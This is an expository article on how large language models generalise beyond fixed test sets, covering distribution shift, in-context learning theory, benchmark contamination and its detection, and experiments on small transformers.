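# How large language models generalise beyond fixed training and test sets: in-context learning and out-of-distribution evaluation

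## Training data, test data and learning from a prompt

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a model's ability to do well on cases that were not part of its training. Researchers usually measure it by collecting a set of examples, training the model on some of them and scoring it on the rest. This method suits a program with one task and a known body of data much better than it suits large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text that outsiders mostly cannot inspect, and users then give them tasks that nobody specified in advance, often by including a few worked examples in the request. Before testing how well such a model handles something new, researchers therefore have to specify what it is new relative to.

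### Splitting the data

Suppose a shop wants to sort its customers' messages into three topics: billing, delivery and faulty goods. Staff label 10,000 old messages by hand. A programmer picks 8,000 of them at random (the training set) and uses them to fit a classifier, a program that assigns each message a topic. The programmer uses the other 2,000 (the test set) only to test the finished classifier. If it gets 1,800 of those right, the shop can expect it to get about 90% of new messages right, give or take a point or so. The standard error of a 90% score on 2,000 independent items is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or 0.7 percentage points.

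This expectation depends on where the further messages come from. Their source can be described as a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of message and topic. The shop's estimate holds if the examples in training, testing and later use are all drawn independently from the same distribution. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Splitting the old messages at random makes this assumption roughly true of the training and test sets, but doesn't make it true of next year's messages.

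Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples works well when the training and test distributions match. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this method can fail badly when the distributions differ. Data is "out-of-distribution", or OOD, if it comes from a different distribution than some reference data, so the term is only meaningful when the reference data is specified.

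### What can change

Write x for a message and y for its topic. The probability of the pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the probability that this message appears, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right topic given that message. Either probability can change while the other stays the same.

Suppose the shop launches a phone app. Messages become short and full of abbreviations, but "wheres my stuff" still belongs under delivery. Only p(x) has changed, which is called covariate shift (statisticians call inputs "covariates").

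Now suppose the messages stay the same, but the shop reorganises so that the billing desk handles refunds for late parcels. The right answer for "My parcel is a week late and I want my money back" was "delivery" on Friday and is "billing" on Monday. This time p(y|x) has changed. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, call this label shift and note that others call it concept shift. Concept shift is the safer name, because many writers use "label shift" for a change in how common each label is, such as a rise in fault reports after a bad batch of kettles.

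The old classifier got Monday's message wrong because nothing in its training or in the message reveals the reorganisation. Hupkes and colleagues remark that when training and test labels contradict each other, it is unclear what good generalisation would be. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but possibly a compliment about mascara. Adding the missing fact to the input resolves the contradiction. Once x includes the kind of product, one rule covers both cases, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift or disappears. Prompting also works by adding missing information to the input.

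The shift is larger still when the task is entirely new. The manager may want to know which customers are about to leave, and a classifier with three outputs cannot give that answer. Hupkes and colleagues treat a change in the set of possible labels as an extreme case of label shift, and they use "full shift" when both the inputs and the rule change. Yu and colleagues observe that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution, so anyone making a claim about OOD performance has to say which shifts the claim covers.

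### Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts

A language model starts as a network with random weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a huge corpus of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Nobody labels the corpus by task, but it includes examples of many tasks, such as complaints with replies, sentences with translations and questions with answers.

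Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights again. It typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. The shop could fine-tune a model on its 8,000 messages.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses scores instead of worked answers. A human rater, another model or an automatic check (such as whether code runs) scores each answer the model produces. The update then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers group this with fine-tuning as "post-training", and according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, efforts to improve capabilities have increasingly focused on this stage. This makes "the training distribution"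 harder to define, because a problem may be unlike nearly everything in the pretraining corpus and still resemble thousands of problems from a later stage.

In-context learning leaves the weights alone. The user writes an instruction, some worked examples or both into the prompt, and the model continues the text. The worked examples go by the name of exemplars or demonstrations. Here is a prompt with three exemplars and a query, written for the shop after its reorganisation:

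> Sort each message into billing, delivery or fault.
>
> My parcel is a week late and I want my money back. → billing
>
> Where is my parcel? → delivery
>
> The kettle trips the fuse. → fault
>
> The lamp arrived after the party, so please refund me. →

The right continuation is "billing". The old classifier would probably answer "delivery", and the shop would have to relabel messages and retrain it to correct this. The first two examples in the prompt together show the language model the new rule, since both concern parcels and only one asks for money. Without the prompt, the model behaves as it did before.

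*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes in-context learning as a choice among candidate answers. Given a query x and a context C, which contains the instruction and exemplars, the model gives each candidate y a score f(y, C, x) and predicts the one with the highest score. Only C and x vary between uses.

Brown and colleagues named the settings by the number of exemplars: zero-shot for an instruction alone, one-shot for a single exemplar and few-shot for more. Their few-shot tests usually used 10 to 100 exemplars, as many as fitted into GPT-3's 2,048-token limit. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Elsewhere in machine learning, "few-shot learning" often refers to a different procedure, in which the weights are updated on a handful of examples.

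Researchers disagree about whether "learning" is the right word. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents in-context learning as learning that happens while the model is in use. But a footnote by Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the exemplars or recognises one that it met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, keeps their broad definition, in which in-context learning means performing a task from what the prompt contains, with the weights unchanged. But it notes that practitioners often reserve the term for cases where the model seems to pick up something new. Under the broad definition, a gain from 64.3% to 71.2% counts as in-context learning whether the model learned the task or recognised it. General-knowledge exemplars can hardly teach the answers to other general-knowledge questions, so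 at least some of that gain probably came from showing the model what sort of answer was wanted.

### Pretraining data, exemplars and query

The shop's classifier involves two distributions, one for training and one for testing, but a prompt involves three: the sources of the pretraining data, the exemplars and the query. People can therefore mean different things by "out-of-distribution". Someone used to classical machine learning sees the exemplars as a small training set and the query as a test item, and means that the query differs from the exemplars, while someone who thinks of the model as the product of its corpus means that the whole prompt differs from the corpus.

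The two comparisons can easily give different results. If the exemplars are English emails and the query is a text message in Welsh, the query is OOD relative to the exemplars, even though the corpus probably held plenty of Welsh. If the exemplars and the query are both drawn at random from this week's messages, they are i.i.d. relative to each other, but the whole prompt is OOD relative to pretraining if those messages use product codes that never appeared outside the shop. A model's success in one of these cases is poor evidence of how it will do in the other.

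Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, made the distinction precise by working with transformers (the network design behind large language models) that they trained from scratch on numbers instead of text. Each prompt hides a randomly chosen function, the exemplars are inputs with that function's outputs, and the model has to predict the output for a query. The functions and inputs have one pair of distributions in training and may have another in testing, and the query has a distribution of its own. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, gave names to the possible mismatches:

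| Name | What differs | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task shift | The rules behind the training prompts and the rule behind the test prompt | A refund policy unlike any in the training data |
| Covariate shift | The inputs in the training prompts and the inputs in the test prompt | Messages in a style that was rare in the training data |
| Query shift | The exemplars' inputs and the query | Emails as exemplars, a text message as query |

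They then proved which of these a very simple transformer can tolerate. It has one layer and a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. Every task is a hidden vector w, and the right output for an input x is the product w·x. After training on long prompts, the model's prediction is approximately

x_query · Λ⁻¹ · (average of y x over the exemplars)

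where Λ is the covariance of the training inputs, a matrix that records how widely they spread and in which directions. With many exemplars, the average comes close to Λ′w, where Λ′ is the covariance of the inputs in this particular prompt. If Λ′ equals Λ the two cancel and leave x_query·w, which is correct for any w and any query. So the model copes with task shift, and with query shift too as long as there are enough exemplars. If Λ′ differs from Λ nothing cancels. In one dimension, with inputs of variance 1 in training and variance 4 in the prompt, the prediction comes out four times too large.

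The same model therefore passes two tests that people would call out-of-distribution and fails a third, because its weights encode a fact about the training inputs that examples in the prompt cannot correct. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, larger, nonlinear transformers did better under covariate shift, especially after training on prompts with varied inputs, so this failure does not carry over to chatbots.

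The names of these shifts can also be confusing. Covariate shift classically means a difference between training inputs and test inputs. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) defines it, as Zhang and colleagues do, as a difference between the pretraining inputs and the inputs in the prompt. A reader who thinks of the exemplars as the training set would also call the Welsh text message a covariate shift, but the table lists it as a query shift.

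"OOD relative to pretraining" is ambiguous, because the task, the inputs or the wording of the instruction can each be unfamiliar. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, focus on tasks, asking whether a model trained on one region of a space of tasks can handle the rest. They argue that broader training cannot remove the problem, because there will always be tasks the model has not seen. Theoretical work has often avoided the problem by assuming that the pretraining tasks and the test task come from the same distribution. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) drops that assumption. It proves that, under certain conditions, the loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two distributions, though nobody knows that distance for a commercial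 model.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) is about the instruction in a prompt. In Indian English, "please revert" means "please reply", while in programming text "revert" mostly means "undo". The word is common in the training corpus and replying is a familiar task, but the corpus may never have paired them. In the paper's idealised model, one odd instruction removes a fixed amount of evidence for the right task, and each exemplar adds some back. If the instruction removes ten units and each exemplar adds half a unit, twenty exemplars cancel the loss, and the remaining error then shrinks exponentially as more are added. This result applies to a real model only if that model stays close to the idealised one. When every exemplar has its own odd instruction, the losses can grow as fast as the evidence.

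When exemplars have wrong labels, it is hard to tell whether a model does worse because the prompt is unlike its pretraining data or because the exemplars disagree with the query. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) uses mislabelled exemplars as a stand-in for distance from pretraining, which is hard to measure directly. The reasoning is that wrong answers contradict the patterns of the training text, so the model gives them a low probability, and low probability is a sign of unfamiliar material. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a wrong label also makes the exemplars disagree with the query, whose correct answer has not changed. That disagreement alone can do harm. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) reports that transformers doing regression from exemplars improved with more exemplars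 when the concept shift was mild and got worse with more when it was severe. This is what one would expect if the exemplars follow one rule and the query another, because each extra exemplar then adds evidence for the wrong rule.

### An attempt at a common vocabulary

Hupkes and colleagues sorted generalisation studies in language processing along five axes. The first is why a study tests generalisation, such as for practical use or fairness. The second is the type of generalisation it tests, such as transfer to a new language or new combinations of familiar parts. The third is the kind of data shift, and the fourth is the shift's source, which ranges from naturally different collections of text to wholly artificial data. The fifth, which they call the locus, is the stages between which the shift occurs, such as training and test, or pretraining and test. Their preprint classifies 619 experiments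 from 449 papers, and the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments.

The locus axis is the useful one here because it requires authors to name the reference data. But the scheme treats in-context learning as having an empty training set, so the exemplars count as part of the test input, and a mismatch between them and the query has no separate locus.

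In the preprint's survey, Hupkes and colleagues also needed a category besides covariate, label and full shift. They called it "assumed" shift, where researchers say they are testing generalisation but never check how the test data relates to the training data. The share of such studies had risen over the preceding years, and most of them ran a pretrained model directly on a test. Hupkes and colleagues think the likely reason is the growth of pretraining corpora that are too large to analyse and often not public. Without access to the corpus, an experimenter cannot rule out contamination, which occurs when test items or near copies of them appear in the training data.

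## The argument that held-out test scores miss how language models generalise

A held-out score carries a guarantee with few conditions. Let p be a model's true accuracy on some source of test items, meaning the share it would get right if it answered everything the source could produce. Let p̂ be its measured accuracy on n independent draws from that source. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how often the two are far apart:

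P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With n = 1,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. So measured accuracy is within about 4.3 percentage points of true accuracy with 95% confidence. A margin based on the standard error is narrower (about 1.9 points for a model with 90% accuracy), but Hoeffding's margin holds whatever the true accuracy is and needs no approximation.

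The inequality holds however the model works. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that the validity of this kind of test depends only on i.i.d. sampling, so the guarantee is the same for a network with a trillion weights as for a rule of thumb. The conditions are all on the data. The test items must be independent draws and must not have influenced the model, and p is the accuracy only on the source they were drawn from.

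Ordinary machine learning already departs slightly from these conditions, and language models depart from them much more. In the ordinary case, if a programmer tries 100 versions of a classifier on the same 1,000 items and keeps the best, the items have influenced the choice. The margin of error must then widen from 4.3 to 6.4 points to cover all 100 versions at once.

### Contamination

Outsiders usually can't check whether a model's training data included the test. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly rating of how much AI developers disclose, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Training data was among the topics companies were most opaque about.

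A test can leak through copies of its items, and *Excess Separability* (2026) also lists paraphrases, the document a question came from, and discussions of the benchmark. It notes that these inflate scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

The best evidence on how common this is comes from Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. The data for one reinforcement learning stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. (The developers have since fixed this.) The researchers also found "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model what it needs to solve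 it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests.

Developers filter their data mostly by looking for matching strings. GPT-3's filter, which searches for shared runs of 13 words, would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried would together have removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

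How much of this counts as contamination is debatable. The language model that searched for duplicates also counted training items that pose a broader task than the test item. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code contains such functions. A student who flattened lists in class hasn't cheated when the exam asks for it. But the exam then doesn't show how the student handles unfamiliar problems, and people often cite benchmark scores as evidence of how models handle them.

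In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured experimentally how much a leak raises the score. Each of 2,048 tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary private fact that a model could not work out by reasoning. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the fact and the other had not. The copies without the fact scored about 25%, which is chance. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain (3.2 to 10.3 points), while changing the names and structure of the data reduced it to between 2.8 and 5.6 points.

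The whole gain must come from exposure, since the model could not have got the answers any other way. Its size depends on Singh's settings, such as repeating each training record 32 times, so the result does not justify subtracting ten points from a commercial model's score.

### What contamination detectors can establish

Without the training data, an auditor has to infer exposure to a benchmark from the model's behaviour. One method uses the order of the benchmark's items. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not consistently assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. A consistent preference for the published order is good evidence of exposure, and the method gives a valid p-value. But *Excess Separability* notes that the method detects only exposure to the dataset as a file, and misses paraphrases or items that leaked one at a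 time.

Another method, dataset inference, compares the model's behaviour on the suspect items with its behaviour on items it certainly has not seen. This works only if both sets come from the same distribution. A third method, CoDeC, puts other items from the same benchmark into the prompt. These extra items usually help the model predict unfamiliar text, but with memorised text they help little or make its predictions worse. CoDeC's score is the share of items on which the model becomes less confident.

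*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods of detecting whether a model has been exposed to a benchmark: dataset inference, a variant with synthetic reference data, and CoDeC. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 results were correct. In one trial, on models with a published training corpus, CoDeC gave high scores to both the training and test portions, so it was right half the time. Dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases in the same trial, because the corpus came with a real held-out portion to compare against. On benchmarks whose training and test portions differed in distribution, dataset inference gave false positives because of that difference. An auditor of a commercial model seldom has the reference set that dataset inference needs, since finding items that the model certainly hasn't seen is the original problem.

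Providers of commercial models also tend to hide the token probabilities that most detectors use. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether context changes the model's most likely next token. On 11 open models, a corpus the model was trained on scored higher than one it wasn't about 95% of the time. The method was unreliable on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. On Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that were probably in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. One likely reason is that strong models predict ordinary text so well that context rarely changes their top prediction. Lau and colleagues add that such evidence cannot prove that a developer trained on specific data.

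People also treat a drop in accuracy on reworded questions as a sign of memorisation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail the original wording and then succeed on a paraphrase. Memorising the original can't explain that, so when models succeed on the original and fail a paraphrase, some of those failures are probably due to sensitivity to wording too. An auditor should count the changes in each direction and look at the difference between the two counts.

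A positive result from a well-designed detector is decent evidence that a model was exposed to the test data, but not that the exposure affected its score. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the model was not exposed. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), no single method covers every type of contamination, and a benchmark that is clean today may be contaminated by the next web crawl.

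### Training towards a test that has not leaked

Writing new benchmark questions every month and keeping them secret until the test stops developers from training on copies, but they can still train on thousands of similar questions that they collect or generate. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, an essay on what to evaluate in 2026, Shashwat Goel argues that developers now need only a description of a distribution to optimise for it. They can afford to commission targeted data, and they can use the models themselves to turn existing data into the required form. Goel concludes that even "live" benchmarks with fresh questions no longer work unless their distribution keeps drifting unpredictably.

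Hoeffding's inequality still holds here because the new questions are independent of the model, so the score is an accurate estimate of accuracy on questions of that kind. The problem lies in generalising from those questions to mathematics or programming as a whole, and keeping the test items more secure doesn't solve it.

Spiesberger and colleagues showed the effect with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on the originals. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half they had held out. A researcher using a random held-out split would therefore have concluded that the model had generalised, which is true in a narrow sense.

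Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed around 28%, but guessing gives 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard for the model to show any gain. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no benefit and sometimes did harm, while training on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%. In a more realistic run, the 10,000 training examples included four duplicates of each chosen MuSR problem, and accuracy on the held-out half was 10 to 11 points higher than for a model trained on clean data.

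Familiarity with a type of test can also distort comparisons between models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with versions that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model with reinforcement learning, first on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, where they rewarded each answer that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. After this training the gap almost vanished, though a version trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead.

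They conclude that much of the original gap came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. This may be right, but the short course is also training in mathematics, similar to what some of the fine-tuned versions had received. The base model could have learned the same skills from the course rather than revealing skills it already had. Wang and Heckel found nearly equal accuracy on questions left out of the course, so the model is unlikely to have just memorised the questions, but it could still have learned new skills from the course.

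### Models with the same loss and different behaviour

Even a perfect score on unlimited, uncontaminated test data would leave a gap, according to Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*. Their argument is about the loss that pretraining minimises, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Let p be the distribution of the text and q the model's distribution. Apart from a constant, the expected loss on test data is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which breaks up into one term for each possible beginning s of a text:

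KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · KL(p(next token | s) ‖ q(next token | s))

Each term has the weight p(s), the probability that a text begins with s. If a beginning never occurs, its weight is zero, and the model can continue it in any way without changing the loss.

Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny language whose texts are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. The texts follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the rule about order, so it has probability zero under the training distribution. A model could still follow the rule about numbers by adding two b's, but doing so would not lower its training loss.

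They trained transformers on this language and gave them eight-letter prompts that broke the order rule. The models balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while untrained models never did. The researchers also trained one model with extra data meant to encourage balancing and another with extra data meant to discourage it. All three kinds of model reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

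Hardly any prompt in real text has a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. If a certain kind of prompt makes up one billionth of all contexts, and a model's loss on it is worse by 5 units, its average loss goes up by 0.000000005, which no test could detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning. For an idealised text distribution in which in-context learning provably works, there is another distribution, arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence, for which in-context learning fails on sufficiently long prompts. The two distributions differ only on a few sequences that look like lists of exemplars, which become extremely rare as they get longer.

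This proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them. The 43.7% suggests that it often doesn't, since nothing in the loss rewarded balancing. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the result to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Their paper therefore gives a reason not to infer behaviour outside the pretraining distribution from the loss, but it doesn't show that this behaviour is bad. Finding out requires testing the behaviour directly, which raises the question of how many tests are needed.

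### The cost of testing many distributions

Chatbots with many kinds of users are evaluated on test sets of fixed size. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* (Cao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) calls the mismatch between bounded tests and models' growing abilities the "evaluation generalization issue". Wu and colleagues quantified part of the burden this places on an evaluator who wants to estimate a model's average loss in each of m environments, with every estimate accurate to within ε.

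Suppose a chain of 100 shops wants to know how well a classifier handles the messages at each shop. If the shops have nothing in common, results from one don't help predict results at the others. Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of tests then has to grow in proportion to m/ε², where m is the number of shops and ε is the margin of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, margins of 4.3 percentage points that hold for all 100 shops at once, with 95% confidence, take about 2,250 messages per shop, or 225,000 in total.

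If the shops' messages overlap, one pool of tests can serve them all. The evaluator draws messages from a common distribution q and, when estimating the loss for shop i, gives each message z the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z). Messages that are common at that shop count for more, and messages that never occur there count for nothing. Very uneven weights make the estimate noisy, because a few messages dominate it. The χ² divergence measures this unevenness:

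χ²(pᵢ‖q) = Σ q(z) · (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)²

The χ²-radius, V, is the largest of these values across the shops when the evaluator has chosen the pool q that makes this largest value as small as possible. In other words, it measures how badly the best single pool fits the environment that it fits worst. With failure probability δ, the number of tests needed is at most on the order of

(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε²

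Suppose the pool contains 1,000 equally common types of message, and each shop receives its own selection of 500 types in equal numbers. Every weight is then 2 or 0, so each χ² divergence is 1 and V is at most 1. Going from 100 shops to 10,000 raises the bound by only about 60%, because m, the number of shops, appears inside a logarithm. If no two shops share any type of message, V is m − 1 and the bound is again roughly proportional to the number of shops.

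Wu and colleagues also show that a broad class of testing methods cannot avoid a burden proportional to V, provided that no environment gives much probability to messages that are very rare in the pool. Whether this holds without that condition is an open problem. A bigger limitation in practice is that the evaluator must know every environment in advance and how probable each message is in it. A chain of shops could estimate this from its records, but nobody has this information for the users of a general chatbot.

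All of this concerns averages. Wu and colleagues have a negative result about certifying that a model follows a rule without exception. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick two 32-bit numbers to add. Suppose a program gets a billion of these wrong, all in one block, and the rest right. A million random tests would have about one chance in 18,000 of hitting the block, so the program would almost certainly score 100%.

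The proof covers simple logic circuits, and Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for neural networks. One error in 18 billion additions hardly matters to most users, so the result mainly affects claims of perfection or of safety against an adversary looking for the block. The result also assumes that the evaluator knows little about how the program works. In some restricted classes of program, a program that makes any error is wrong on half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it.

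### Putting everything in distribution

Many people in the field would accept much of this argument but ask why it matters. If training data covers enough of what users want, models will mostly face problems close to their training examples. Interpolation, or filling in between those examples, may then serve users as well as a deeper kind of generalisation would. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discusses how far developers could get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution", a phrase from the writer Steve Newman. Its author doubts that this approach has any limit in principle.

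The essay starts from the fact that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In Epoch AI's data, a single statistical component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. There are two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on many kinds of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all the abilities at once.

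Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component. It picks out Claude models from 2024 and 2025, which were good at multi-step computer tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus at the time. The component is only borderline significant, though, and Epoch AI gives more weight to how heavily developers spend on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if one ability drove everything. A better test would be whether scores on a really unusual benchmark follow the general component, but nobody can tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model without access to its training data.

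Whether a model interpolates makes no practical difference to a user whose requests are all well covered, so the disagreement is about users whose requests are not. Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, reply that nobody knows the space of all problems, so nobody knows where a model that relies on memorisation will fail. They add that the world keeps changing, which makes continual memorisation impractical. Goel similarly argues that the number of distributions people can describe grows combinatorially, and that each new ability leads users to try something else. But Goel also thinks that models generalise well to many unfamiliar requests, especially ones that combine things they have seen, which makes the coverage strategy more promising than a simple count of distributions would suggest.

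The strategy's success therefore depends on how much training in one area helps in others. If it helps a lot, developers can leave large gaps in their coverage. If it helps little, Epoch AI thinks models can still improve in every area, but developers will have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. Benchmark scores alone do not distinguish the two cases, because they would rise in both. Spiesberger and colleagues accept adding common tasks to the training data as a legitimate goal, and ask only that people disclose it when they report the scores.

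### What a fixed split still does well

These objections apply only weakly to the shop from the previous section. Its messages are private and its task is narrow, so a random test set works well until the messages or the rules change.

Fixed tests are especially good for comparing two systems, because both can answer the same items. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 items, system A gets 30 right that system B gets wrong, B gets 10 right that A gets wrong, and the two are both right or both wrong on the rest. A leads by 2 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. If each system had been tested on a separate random set of 1,000 items, with accuracy near 90%, the standard error would have been about 1.3, and a 2-point lead could easily have been due to chance. Using the same items also ensures that neither system gets an easier test.

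Models can differ in how well their training has prepared them for a particular benchmark. Wang and Heckel found that models, tested as released, ranked differently on two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings agreed much better after every model had received the same short training. A comparison on a public benchmark is therefore most trustworthy between systems with similar training histories, such as two prompts for the same model. When the histories differ, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related control benchmark on which the models score well above chance. A gain on the target benchmark but not on the control suggests that the model has learned more about the test than about the subject.

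## Experiments on small transformers whose training data is fully known

Researchers can avoid relying on undisclosed training data by generating all the data themselves. They train a transformer from random weights on artificial problems only, so they know every problem in its training set and can state exactly how a test problem differs. The drawback is that these problems are small exercises in arithmetic or symbol manipulation, and the model learns nothing else.

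Most of these experiments use the prompts of Garg and colleagues, in which the model predicts the next output of a hidden function, such as y = 1.7x. The model trains on millions of these prompts, adjusting its weights to reduce the squared error of its predictions. The experimenter then freezes the weights and tests the model on a function that never appeared in training. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on linear functions predicts new ones about as accurately as least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line. But their new functions mostly came from the same distribution as the training functions, so a model could have succeeded in more than one way.

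### Averaging over known slopes or fitting a new one

Suppose every training function has the form y = wx plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the slope w is 1 in half of the functions and 2 in the other half. A prompt gives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and asks for the output at x = 3.

One sensible method is to average over the trained slopes, giving each a weight according to how well it explains the pairs. Goddard and colleagues write this Bayesian estimate for a continuous range of tasks. For a short list of slopes it becomes

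ŵ = Σ w · p(w) · p(pairs | w) / Σ p(w) · p(pairs | w)

Slope 1 misses the two outputs by 2 and 4, so its squared errors add up to 20. Slope 2 misses by 1 and 2, which gives 5. With unit Gaussian noise, the pairs are exp((20 − 5)/2), or about 1,800, times as likely under slope 2 as under slope 1. The estimate ŵ is therefore 1.999, and the prediction at x = 3 is almost exactly 6.

Least squares ignores the training slopes. Its estimate is Σxy / Σx² = (3 + 12)/(1 + 4) = 3, so it predicts 9.

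Which answer is better depends on where the hidden function came from. If it came from the training distribution, its slope must be 2, and least squares has fitted the noise. If its slope is instead 3, the Bayesian average is wrong, and more exemplars won't correct it. Further points on the line y = 3x only put more weight on slope 2, and an average of 1 and 2 can't exceed 2.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the level of task diversity (the number and spread of different tasks in training) at which transformers switch between two kinds of behaviour. They trained each model on a fixed set of linear functions. Models trained on small sets behaved like the Bayesian average over the set. Models trained on more than roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ functions (16,000 to 33,000) did better than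 that average on new linear functions.

In *Pretraining data mixtures enable narrow model selection capabilities in transformer models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on several types of function. The models could identify which type a prompt contained, but they did badly on weighted averages of functions from different types and on extreme versions of functions they had trained on.

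### Functions of a type absent from training

*Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model does when nothing in its training fits the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained three transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each on a different type of function: linear functions of 20 inputs, functions that square each input before weighting it, and small neural networks. They tested each transformer on all three types and compared it with ordinary models of each type, fitted directly to the exemplars by gradient descent.

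Each transformer's error fell almost to zero on the type of function it was trained on, but on a different type it approached the error of the ordinary model the transformer had been trained to imitate. A transformer trained on linear functions therefore predicts roughly what the best linear fit would when given examples from a quadratic function, and that prediction can be useless. For the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) from y = x², the least-squares line through the origin has slope (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so it predicts 0 at x = 2 instead of 4.

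Error on unfamiliar types spiked at exactly 20 exemplars, the number of weights to estimate, which is another sign of linear fitting. With as many exemplars as weights, a linear fit can pass through every point, even when the data aren't linear, and it becomes very unstable.

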